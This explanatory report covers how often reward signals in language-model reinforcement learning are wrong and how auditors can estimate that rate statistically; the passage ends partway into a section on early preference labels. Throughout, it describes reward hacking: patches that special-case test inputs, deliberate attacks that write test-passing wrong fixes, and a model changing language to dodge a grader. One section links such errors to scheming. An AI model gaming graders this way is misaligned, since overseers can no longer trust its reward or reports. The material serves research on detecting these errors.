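# Measuring how often reward signals in frontier reinforcement learning are wrong

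## Reward signals, graders and what counts as an error

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring procedure turns each attempt into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that behaviour with high rewards becomes more likely. Companies that build large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with impressive gains in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

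Rewards are sometimes wrong. For example, a checker may reject a correct answer because of its notation, or a test suite may pass a program that does not work. Measuring how often this happens is hard, because counting the errors requires a more accurate way of judging responses than the one already in use.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a way of choosing a response to a prompt. An episode is one attempt at a task, from prompt to reward, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt. A trajectory can be half a page of algebra or much longer. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent that repairs software take up to 100 turns of running commands and editing files before the episode ends.

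In a round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, produces several responses to the same task prompt. The responses differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader, meaning whatever turns a response into a reward, then scores each one, in the simplest case with a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely.

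A widely used algorithm of this sort is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It gives response number *i*, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the rewards in the group and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose eight responses to one question earn three 1s and five 0s. The mean is 0.375, so each rewarded response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. If all eight earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the group contributes no learning signal.

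On a harder question, where only one response in eight earns a reward, that response's advantage is about +2.65, twice as large as in the previous example. If the reward was a mistake, training reinforces the mistake twice as strongly. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which narrows the gap to 0.875 against 0.625.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest graders are answer checkers, which extract the final answer from a response, standardize the notation and compare the result with a stored reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that a checker comparing strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, although they are the same number.

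For code, the grader is usually a test suite, which runs the program and checks its behavior. A typical training task for a software agent has a written description of a bug (the issue), the tests, and a reference solution, which is the code change (the patch) that the task's makers treat as correct. The agent reads the issue, and the tests determine its reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a patch that had passed such tests and contained a special case for the exact item the test checked.

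When a program or reference answer determines the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The grader is therefore often called a "verifier" in the literature.

Many requests, such as one for a draft letter, have no answer key. For these, developers can train a reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences between responses and then scores new ones. The training system that Guo and colleagues describe can include a reward model alongside a code executor, an answer matcher and a format checker, so one training run can contain several graders, each with its own mistakes.

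An AI judge is a language model prompted or specially trained to grade responses, often using a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual setup, where a judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results into one reward. A rubric for a medical question might have one criterion for naming the likely cause and another for warning about a dangerous drug combination.

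Human raters are the oldest kind of grader. They may score responses directly or supply the comparisons used to train a reward model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on deception in training, borrows a thought experiment from Piper about how raters might err. Someone asks a model whether it wants to help humans. The model could reply with a warm yes, or it could say that it has many aims, some of which do not help humans at all. A rater would plausibly score the warm reply higher, even if the other were more accurate.

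### Error rates

A reward is wrong when it differs from the intended reward, which is the reward the response would get if someone judged it by what the designers wanted. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) imagine a ground-truth verifier that always returns the intended reward, but note that such a verifier is often too expensive or technically infeasible in real training. Auditors therefore use a substitute, which also makes errors.

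The intended reward also depends on what the designers want from a response. A right answer reached through bad reasoning should be rewarded if they only want correct final answers, but should get nothing if they want valid reasoning.

With that settled, a false positive is a response that earns reward although it fails the intended task, and a false negative is a response that does the intended task and earns no reward. Four rates follow:

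- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that earn reward.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that earn none.
- The overall error rate is the share of all responses with the wrong reward, in either direction.
- The wrongly rewarded share is the fraction of rewarded responses that are false positives.

Papers often report precision and recall instead. Precision is one minus the wrongly rewarded share, and recall is one minus the FNR.

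Suppose a grader with an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10% scores 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct. It rewards 270 of the correct responses and 35 of the 700 incorrect ones. It therefore makes 65 errors (30 false negatives and 35 false positives), an overall error rate of 6.5%. But the update pushes the policy towards the 305 rewarded responses, and 35 of those, or 11.5%, are wrong.

The same grader looks very different on easier or harder tasks:

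| Correct responses out of 1,000 | Correct and rewarded | Incorrect and rewarded | Overall error rate | Wrongly rewarded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 (on average) | 5.25% | 51% |

Nothing about the grader changes from row to row. As the tasks get harder its overall error rate goes down, because most responses are now incorrect and it handles those well, while the wrongly rewarded share climbs from under 1% to about half. In general, if a fraction *p* of responses is correct,

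$$\text{wrongly rewarded share} = \frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-p)}{\text{FPR}\,(1-p) + (1-\text{FNR})\,p}$$

so anyone who reports this share, or precision, should also report how hard the tasks were for the policy that produced the responses. In training, *p* does not stand still. It rises as the policy improves, and developers also change it by hand: Liu and colleagues, for instance, retire tasks that their policy always solves and tasks that it repeatedly fails.

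One more number turns up throughout the literature, Youden's J, which comes from medical testing:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

In the example, a correct response earns 0.90 on average and an incorrect one 0.05, so J, the difference between them, is 0.85. This difference matters because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so a bonus that every response receives cancels out. Gupta and Joshi explain that if errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the learning signal before division by the standard deviation is J times what a perfect grader would give. The reward carries no information about correctness when J is 0, and incorrect responses earn more on average than correct ones when J is negative.

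J combines the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) into one number, so graders with similar J values can make very different errors. In the survey, an AI judge tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%, for a J of about 0.50. In a different test, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%, for a J of about 0.59. If each kept its rates on a batch with 30% correct responses, wrong answers would make up 48% of the responses the judge rewarded and 7% of those the reward model rewarded.

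All of these rates require a yes-or-no reward. A reward model outputs a score on a continuous scale, so an auditor has to either pick a cut-off or count how often the model scores the worse of two responses higher.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two graders with the same error rate can make their errors on different tasks or responses. Egashira and colleagues define an error as random if, among responses with the same intended reward, its probability doesn't depend on the task or the response. A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the response.

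Their experiments illustrate the distinction with sums of several decimal terms, for which a program can check answers perfectly. They damaged the checker on purpose. In some runs it flipped rewards at random. In others it rejected correct answers with a particular piece of mathematical formatting, or rejected everything in English. Other versions accepted answers close to the right number, or any response containing a chosen word such as "python".

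The FPR and FNR stay constant through training if errors are random, but they can change if errors are systematic, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the feature that triggers the error. For example, one model began to answer in Chinese in the run with the ban on English. A measured FPR therefore depends on both the grader and the responses it graded, and the same grader may have a different FPR a few hundred updates later.

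Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A clear example is a word that makes the grader accept wrong answers. A misprint in an answer key is also systematic, since the misprinted answer is always rewarded, but a policy that is given the question only once or twice is unlikely to produce that answer because nothing in the question suggests it. Reward hacking is the general term for getting high reward without doing the intended task.

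The condition "often enough" matters because training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for including one film quotation. A model that already included it about 3.5% of the time showed no visible progress for some 40 updates, then learned to include it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. This reward was intended, but the update rule is the same for a mistaken one. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the grader, and an error that is harmless with one model may be harmful with another.

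The distinction matters because, on the survey's evidence, random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stall or undo it.

### Misapplied criteria and wrong criteria

A grader can return a wrong reward even when it works as designed, most clearly in formal proof. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and its checker certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written. If someone mistranslated the original problem into Lean, a valid proof of the mistranslated statement still earns full reward.

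Software tasks show the same thing on a large scale. Liu and colleagues started from 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference solution, which is the usual check before such tasks go into training. An AI agent then examined each task by writing alternative patches and scoring them. It reported problems that running the tests more carefully would not fix. In 1,233 tasks, the tests covered behaviour the issue did not mention, so a patch could do everything the issue described and still earn no reward. In another 926, the agent concluded that the reference solution did not fix the issue.

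For rubrics, Gupta and Joshi distinguish verifier error, where the judge misapplies a criterion, from specification error, where the criterion itself is wrong. They say a better judge fixes only verifier error. In one medical study in their survey, wrongly credited criteria increased with a weak judge but not with a strong one. Even so, when other judges compared responses without the rubric, on 78.4% of prompts they preferred the model from before training.

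It is not always clear whether an error lies in the criterion or in how it was applied. Suppose a test suite accepts a patch that does not fix the bug. This is an error in application if the criterion is "fixes the bug", but a fault in the criterion if it is "passes these tests". Either way, the patch is a false positive because it fails the intended task. Re-grading responses with a more accurate judge and the same rubric can reveal mistakes in applying the rubric, but not faults in the rubric itself, because both judges share them. To find those, an auditor has to check the rubric against what the designers wanted.

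### Per response, per rewarded response, per task

Published figures for how often the reward is wrong use different denominators. Some are calculated per response, such as the FPR, the FNR and the overall error rate, and others per rewarded response, which gives the wrongly rewarded share. Audits of coding tasks often report the share of tasks whose grader would accept at least one wrong answer.

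The per-task rate is usually by far the largest, and it depends on how hard someone looks for errors. Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The attacking model saw the issue, the tests and the start of the reference solution, and tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference solution on some input. On the same tests, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, and 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The definition of "wrong" matters just as much. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the two figures to 8.2% and 21.8%.

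On a larger scale, Liu and colleagues found that 5,351 of their 17,861 tasks, or 30%, gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch.

These results don't mean that 30% or 58% of rewards in training are wrong, because a loophole produces a wrong reward only when the policy exploits it. Rajan also examined trajectories that had already passed their tests and become training data for open coding agents. In the SWE-smith collection, 60 of 873 patches from such trajectories (6.9%) were wrong fixes. In R2E-Gym, 26 of 485 (5.4%) were wrong, whereas the attack on R2E-Gym tasks had found 2 to 4 of 16 to be hackable (12.5% to 25%). AI models made the final judgment about which fixes were wrong. The samples also leave out patches that matched the reference solution, so the share of wrong fixes among all rewarded trajectories is probably a little lower.

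The wrongly rewarded share can also match or exceed the per-task rate. If one task in a hundred has a loophole, the per-task rate is 1%, but a policy that finds the loophole can collect a wrong reward on every attempt at that task. Converting a per-task rate into a wrongly rewarded share therefore requires knowing how often the policy produces the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

### Wrong rewards and scheming

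People who worry about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training so as to gain power later, have their own reason to want to know how often reward signals are wrong. Scheming is one form of training-gaming, which means performing well in training because the model is aiming at the reward, whatever its further goals. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets, perhaps because the reviews are pleasant in themselves or because they lead to a raise. If the grader were right about every response, aiming at the reward and doing the task would get the same reward, but where it is wrong, the rewards can differ. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent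 that cares only about passing the correct ones gets less reward than an agent that passes the faulty ones too, and training favours whichever got more. The same essay acknowledges that this argument is limited, because many current models probably finish training without ever trying hacks that would have increased their reward. A hack also doesn't prove that a model was aiming at reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats a habit such as hard-coding the answer to a faulty test as ordinary reward hacking, which a model can pick up by rote.

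## Estimating an error rate when the auditor can also be wrong

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee finding a grader's mistakes from only a training run's log of prompts, responses and rewards. A guarantee requires some other source of information about which responses are correct.

### Why the training log is not enough

The proof compares two imaginary training runs with the same prompts, grader, starting model, training algorithm and random choices. Every response the grader accepts is correct in one run, but some are wrong in the other.

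Both runs begin with the same prompt, and the model writes the same response. The grader gives the same reward because its output depends on what the response contains, not on whether the response is correct. So the update and the next response are also the same, and by induction the two logs match to the end of training. A monitor that reads only the log must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. If the random choices differ between runs, the logs still have the same probability distribution, so the monitor's detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

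The log in this proof includes even the model's parameters and gradients. Neither training longer nor sending more responses to the same grader helps. Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify them either. Swapping the right and wrong labels on all accepted responses would leave the log unchanged, so any guess about a particular response is wrong under one of the two labellings.

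The proof assumes that the grader, the prompts and the definition of correctness stay fixed throughout training, that there are no false negatives, and that the training algorithm and the monitor get feedback about correctness only from the grader. The assumption about false negatives matters little here because, as Moya and colleagues point out, allowing them only adds to the possible labellings that fit the log.

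The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about feedback. An engineer who finds a program in a trajectory with a special case for the test input learns something about correctness, but only because she already knows what a real solution looks like. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a monitor with good background knowledge may still do well on a particular task. Estimating an error rate therefore requires either labels from a more accurate judge or an assumption about what wrong responses look like.

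### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues then supply the missing information through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct. Let $g$ be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the acceptance rate fastest, and let $h$ be the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Audits provide an estimate of $h$. Subtracting it from the update discourages errors, but can also discourage correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters. So they first remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

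$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{g^\top g}\,g\right)$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction. For small steps, adding $u$ to the update leaves the growth of the acceptance rate unchanged. With no false negatives, accepted responses are either correct or errors, so whatever $u$ takes away from errors goes to correct responses. The correction still has to be strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward.

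They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace six digits according to a table and write out the resulting 12 digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere, so copying the hint earned the reward. On test prompts, ordinary GRPO training raised the share of answers the grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

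With the correction and an audit of every accepted response, correctness rose to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of accepted responses raised it to 95.2%, with 72 audits per run instead of about 293. Subtracting $h$ without removing anything was slower but ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with the full audit and 96.1% with the quarter audit, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the geometry.

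Seventy-two audits would probably be less effective in a frontier training run. A program supplied the true labels, so the experiment did not test an auditor who makes mistakes. Errors also made up 56% of accepted responses at the start. If one accepted response in a thousand were wrong, 72 random audits would most likely find no errors.

The initial share of errors among accepted responses also affected the outcome of uncorrected training. In simulations where a policy chose among a fixed set of responses, correctness rose throughout training when that share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. This is partly because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of rewarded responses.

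### A sampling audit, step by step

To estimate the error rate, an auditor, which can be a person or a model, re-grades a representative sample of responses. The auditor should first define the population being sampled, such as all responses to mathematics tasks between updates 1,000 and 1,100. A vaguer population makes the result hard to use, because error rates change during training. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one grader that had no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

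Next, the auditor samples rewarded and unrewarded responses separately. Suppose the grader rewarded 40,000 of 100,000 responses, and the auditor draws 500 at random from each group. The auditor re-grades them against the intended task, ideally without seeing the original reward, which could sway the judgment. Assume for now that the auditor makes no mistakes.

| Grader's decision | Responses | Sampled | Errors found | Responses each sampled one represents | Estimated errors |
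|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 40,000 | 500 | 35 | 80 | 2,800 |
| Not rewarded | 60,000 | 500 | 50 | 120 | 6,000 |

The share of rewarded responses that are incorrect is 35 of 500, or 7%, from the first row alone. The FPR and FNR combine both rows, so they need the weights. The grader gave no reward to an estimated 6,000 correct responses and rewarded 37,200, for an FNR of 13.9%. It rewarded an estimated 2,800 of 56,800 incorrect responses, for an FPR of 4.9%. Without the weights, the auditor would have reported an FNR of 9.7% and an FPR of 7.2%.

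Auditing only rejected responses isn't enough to calculate a checker's false positive rate or its false negative rate (FNR), because both also depend on the responses it accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. If every accepted response was also correct, the checker's FNR would be 28% if it had accepted as many responses as it rejected, but 4% if it had accepted nine times as many.

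The weights also let an auditor sample suspicious responses at a higher rate. Each sampled response is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection, so the auditor has to know that probability, and it can't be zero for any response in the population. Moya and colleagues used the same weights when they audited a quarter of accepted responses and counted each error they found four times. Very small selection probabilities produce very large weights, so a few responses can dominate the estimate.

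Unweighted results from a targeted sample are easy to misread. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had people label 5,556 responses to mathematics problems, chosen partly to include cases where four rule-based checkers disagreed. Exact string matching was right on 75.9% of the labelled responses. The checkers disagreed on 1,328 of these, but their average rewards across all responses ranged only from 24.7% to 26.3%, which suggests that disagreements were rarer overall. String matching was therefore probably right much more often on ordinary responses than on this sample.

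Finally, the auditor reports a confidence interval. For 35 errors in 500 independent responses, a standard 95% interval, Wilson's, runs from 5.1% to 9.6%. For the FPR and FNR, a simple method is the bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the sample with replacement thousands of times and records how much the estimate varies. Measuring very rare errors requires much larger samples or a targeted search.

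### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

Real auditors make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors an auditor finds. Sensitivity is the share of wrong responses that the auditor flags, and specificity is the share of right responses that the auditor passes. If a fraction π of rewarded responses is wrong, the auditor flags a fraction

$$f = \text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)$$

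Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The denominator is the auditor's Youden's J, which has to be above zero.

Suppose an auditor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 7% of rewarded responses. The estimate is 0.02/0.75, or 2.7%. Out of 1,000 rewarded responses, about 27 are wrong. The auditor catches 21 of them and also flags 49 right ones, so most of the flags are false alarms. Small changes in the assumed specificity make a large difference:

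| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated wrongly rewarded share when 7% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 0% |
| 80% | 95% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 97% | 5.2% |
| 70% | 95% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.4% |

A two-percentage-point change in the auditor's specificity affects the estimated error rate far more here than a ten-point change in its sensitivity, because the great majority of rewarded responses are right, and specificity applies to those.

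Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes account of this. It requires a calibration set, meaning responses that have both the auditor's verdict and a trusted label. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\frac{\text{sp}(1-\text{sp})}{m_0} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\frac{\text{se}(1-\text{se})}{m_1}\right]$$

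where *n* is the number of audited responses, sp and se are specificity and sensitivity, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of right and wrong responses in the calibration set. With 500 audited responses, 200 right ones and 100 wrong ones, the example gives 2.7% plus or minus 4.9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 7.6%. Auditing 50,000 responses instead of 500 only cuts the margin to 3.9 points. Keeping the audit at 500 and calibrating on 2,000 right responses cuts it to 3.2. When errors are rare, most of the trusted labels should go to checking how often the auditor flags good work.

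*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to an AI classifier that marked pairs of review items as similar or not. The classifier correctly marked 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a specificity of 96.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study therefore set its estimate of the share of similar pairs to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 91% to 99%, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 9%.

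The formula also assumes that the auditor is as accurate on the audited responses as on the calibration set, which can be badly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. In one case, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An auditor calibrated on a policy's early responses therefore needs to be recalibrated later in training.

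Even with a fixed policy, the wrong responses in the calibration set should be ones that the grader rewarded, because these have already passed one check and may be harder to spot than ordinary mistakes, especially if the auditor and the grader are similar models. Artificial mistakes are a weaker test still. The 2.0% FPR given earlier for the reward model AceMath-7B-RM comes from a set whose wrong answers were corrupted versions of correct ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) used error rates estimated in this way to correct rewards during training, and improved accuracy on mathematics tasks by up to 6.7 percentage points. This suggests that rough estimates can be useful for training, but not that they accurately measure how often the reward is wrong.

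### Combining cheap and trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to use an imperfect auditor. It takes the error rate the auditor reports on a large sample and subtracts the amount by which the auditor overstates that rate, measured on a small random subset with trusted labels. Suppose an AI auditor flags 7% of 20,000 rewarded responses as wrong. Experts re-grade 400 of the 20,000, chosen at random, and find 12 wrong (3%), while the auditor flagged 30 of the same 400 (7.5%). The auditor overstates the error rate by 4.5 points on this subset, so the PPI estimate is 7% minus 4.5 points, or 2.5%.

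This method does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It assumes that the trusted labels are correct and that the responses with those labels are a random subset of the population. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the share of wrong responses differs between the trusted subset and the rest, whereas the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays valid as long as the auditor's accuracy is the same in both. Under that assumption, an old calibration set can be reused for Rogan-Gladen, but PPI needs new expert labels for each new population. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when PPI's assumptions hold.

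A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the cheap labels get:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{large}} - \hat{p}_{\text{small}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share that the experts find wrong, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the shares that the AI auditor flags in the large sample and in the experts' subset. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI auditor.

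The weight matters a great deal when errors are rare. For the auditor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a true share of 2.7%, Chen and colleagues' formulas give ordinary PPI about twice the variance of the expert labels alone, even with unlimited AI verdicts, because the false alarms add more noise than the verdicts remove. With the best weight, about 0.3, the variance is 22% lower than with expert labels alone, about the same improvement as adding 29% more expert labels.

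Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen method with having people grade a random sample. With many labels, and an AI auditor whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, human grading alone is more precise if fewer than about 6% of responses are wrong. If both are 99%, the threshold drops to about 1%. When errors are rare, it may therefore be better to spend the whole expert budget on re-grading than on calibrating a cheap AI auditor.

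Sometimes a lab only needs to know whether the error rate is below a limit it has set. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates an AI judge's error rates on a small labelled set, then uses them in a statistical test that controls how often it wrongly declares a model acceptable.

### Estimation without trusted labels

Latent-class models try to do without trusted labels by comparing several auditors with one another. Dawid and Skene developed the best-known one in 1979 to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knew the patients' true condition. The model treats the correct verdict on each response as a hidden variable. A common fitting method takes the majority vote as a first guess and estimates each auditor's sensitivity and specificity against it. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each response is wrong, giving more weight to the more accurate auditors, and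 repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

We can estimate the error rate from several auditors' verdicts because auditors who are often right tend to agree. Three auditors giving yes-or-no verdicts can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The basic model has seven unknowns: the share of wrong responses, plus a sensitivity and a specificity for each auditor. Three auditors are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns, but they leave no spare numbers for checking whether the model is right.

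The model assumes that auditors' mistakes are independent given a response's true status, and that each auditor's accuracy is constant across responses. It also needs some assumption that the auditors are better than chance, because swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well. The independence assumption is hard to defend for AI judges, whose errors are often correlated. If three judges all miss the same kind of fake bug fix, their agreement counts as evidence that the fix is real, and the model produces a low error estimate with high confidence. Adding judges that miss the same errors makes this worse. Expert labels on a few dozen responses that all the judges accepted could at least expose the problem.

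### Several responses to the same prompt

The intervals so far treat audited responses as independent, but GRPO samples them in groups that answer the same prompt. In a group of eight, a checker that rejects one correct answer because it is written as a fraction may well reject the other seven. The intraclass correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if the checker's errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, and 1 if the checker is always either right about the whole group or wrong about the whole group.

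Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems and found an intraclass correlation of 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.56. For *k* audited responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With all eight responses this is 1 + 7 × 0.53, or about 4.7. Eight responses to one prompt then carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. For an audit of 800 responses, the choice of prompts makes a large difference:

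| Responses audited per prompt | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.53 | 523 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.59 | 309 |
| 8 | 100 | 4.71 | 170 |

An interval that ignores clustering in the last row would be less than half as wide as it should be.

Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If the checker makes few mistakes on easy problems and many on hard ones, errors will cluster by prompt even if they are independent within each prompt. The cause doesn't affect the audit's interval, because clustering reduces the information either way. But the correlation of 0.53 doesn't prove that responses share errors because they share a format.

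The correlation itself is also uncertain. Xin calculated it from the rule-based checkers' verdicts and the stored answers, without the human labels, so some of the checker errors it counts may not be real. It also varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. An auditor working on code or rubrics should estimate it separately.

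The simplest remedy is to audit one response per prompt. If the auditor picks one rewarded response from each prompt that has any, each pick should be weighted by the number of rewarded responses to that prompt. Otherwise, prompts with few rewarded responses will have too much influence. Auditing several responses per prompt may make sense for software tasks, because an expert who has spent an hour understanding a codebase can judge a second patch quickly. In that case, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts with all their audited responses. The study of AI reviewers similarly resampled its 82 papers rather than the individual pairs.

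## Agreement between human raters and between AI judges

For work without an answer key, such as a draft contract or a medical conversation, the trusted labels usually come from experts. Developers often report how much these experts disagree as a sign of label quality. Disagreement implies a minimum error rate but not a maximum, because experts can agree on a wrong label.

### How an agreement study works

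In an agreement study, two or more raters grade the same responses without seeing each other's grades. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses that two raters graded the same. This share can be high even when the grades are not very informative, because two raters who almost always choose "pass" will agree most of the time by chance.

In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse images from biology, an expert and an AI judge checked the agents' work against the same rubric. They agreed on 97% of the 221 items marked critical. The expert marked only eight of these items as failed, and the judge also marked four of those eight as failed. The other counts below follow from the published agreement and kappa.

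| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passed | 210 | 3 |
| Expert failed | 4 | 4 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their pass rates but passed items at random. In the example, $p_o$ is 96.8%. The expert passed 96.4% of items and the judge 96.8%, so at random both would pass an item 93.3% of the time and both would fail it 0.1% of the time, which makes $p_e$ 93.4%. Kappa is therefore 3.4/6.6, or 0.52, about halfway between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Across all 922 items that both graded, the expert and the judge agreed less often, on 87%, but kappa was higher, at 0.67.

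The bottom row of the table is more useful than kappa to someone worried about wrong rewards. The judge passed four of the eight items that the expert failed. If the expert was right, the judge's false positive rate is 50%, although the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 78% because the sample is so small.

Kappa also depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose two raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of responses. They agree on 82% of responses regardless of that share, but kappa is 0.64 if half of the responses are correct and 0.25 if 95% are. A low kappa can therefore come from careless raters or from a batch in which nearly every response is correct.

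Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is interpreted like kappa, but it also works with more than two raters, missing grades and numerical scores.

### What agreement implies about error

Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question and each errs independently with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

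$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

If the raters are better than chance, agreement of 82% then implies that each is wrong 10% of the time.

If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the probability of agreement is $1 - 2e(1-e)(1-\rho)$:

| Each rater's error rate | Agreement if errors are independent | Agreement if errors have a correlation of 0.4 |
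|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 82% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68% | 80.8% |
| 30% | 58% | 74.8% |

Agreement of about 81% could mean an error rate of 10% or 20%, depending on how correlated the raters' errors are, which the agreement study doesn't measure. If the correlation is 1, the raters agree on everything, including their errors.

The lower bound on rater error is more reliable. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate, whatever biases they share.

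### Early preference labels

OpenAI and Anthropic published agreement figures when they began training language models on human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labellers picked the best of several responses, so chance agreement was below 50%. They chose the same response 38% of the time on a summarization task and 44% on a sentiment task.

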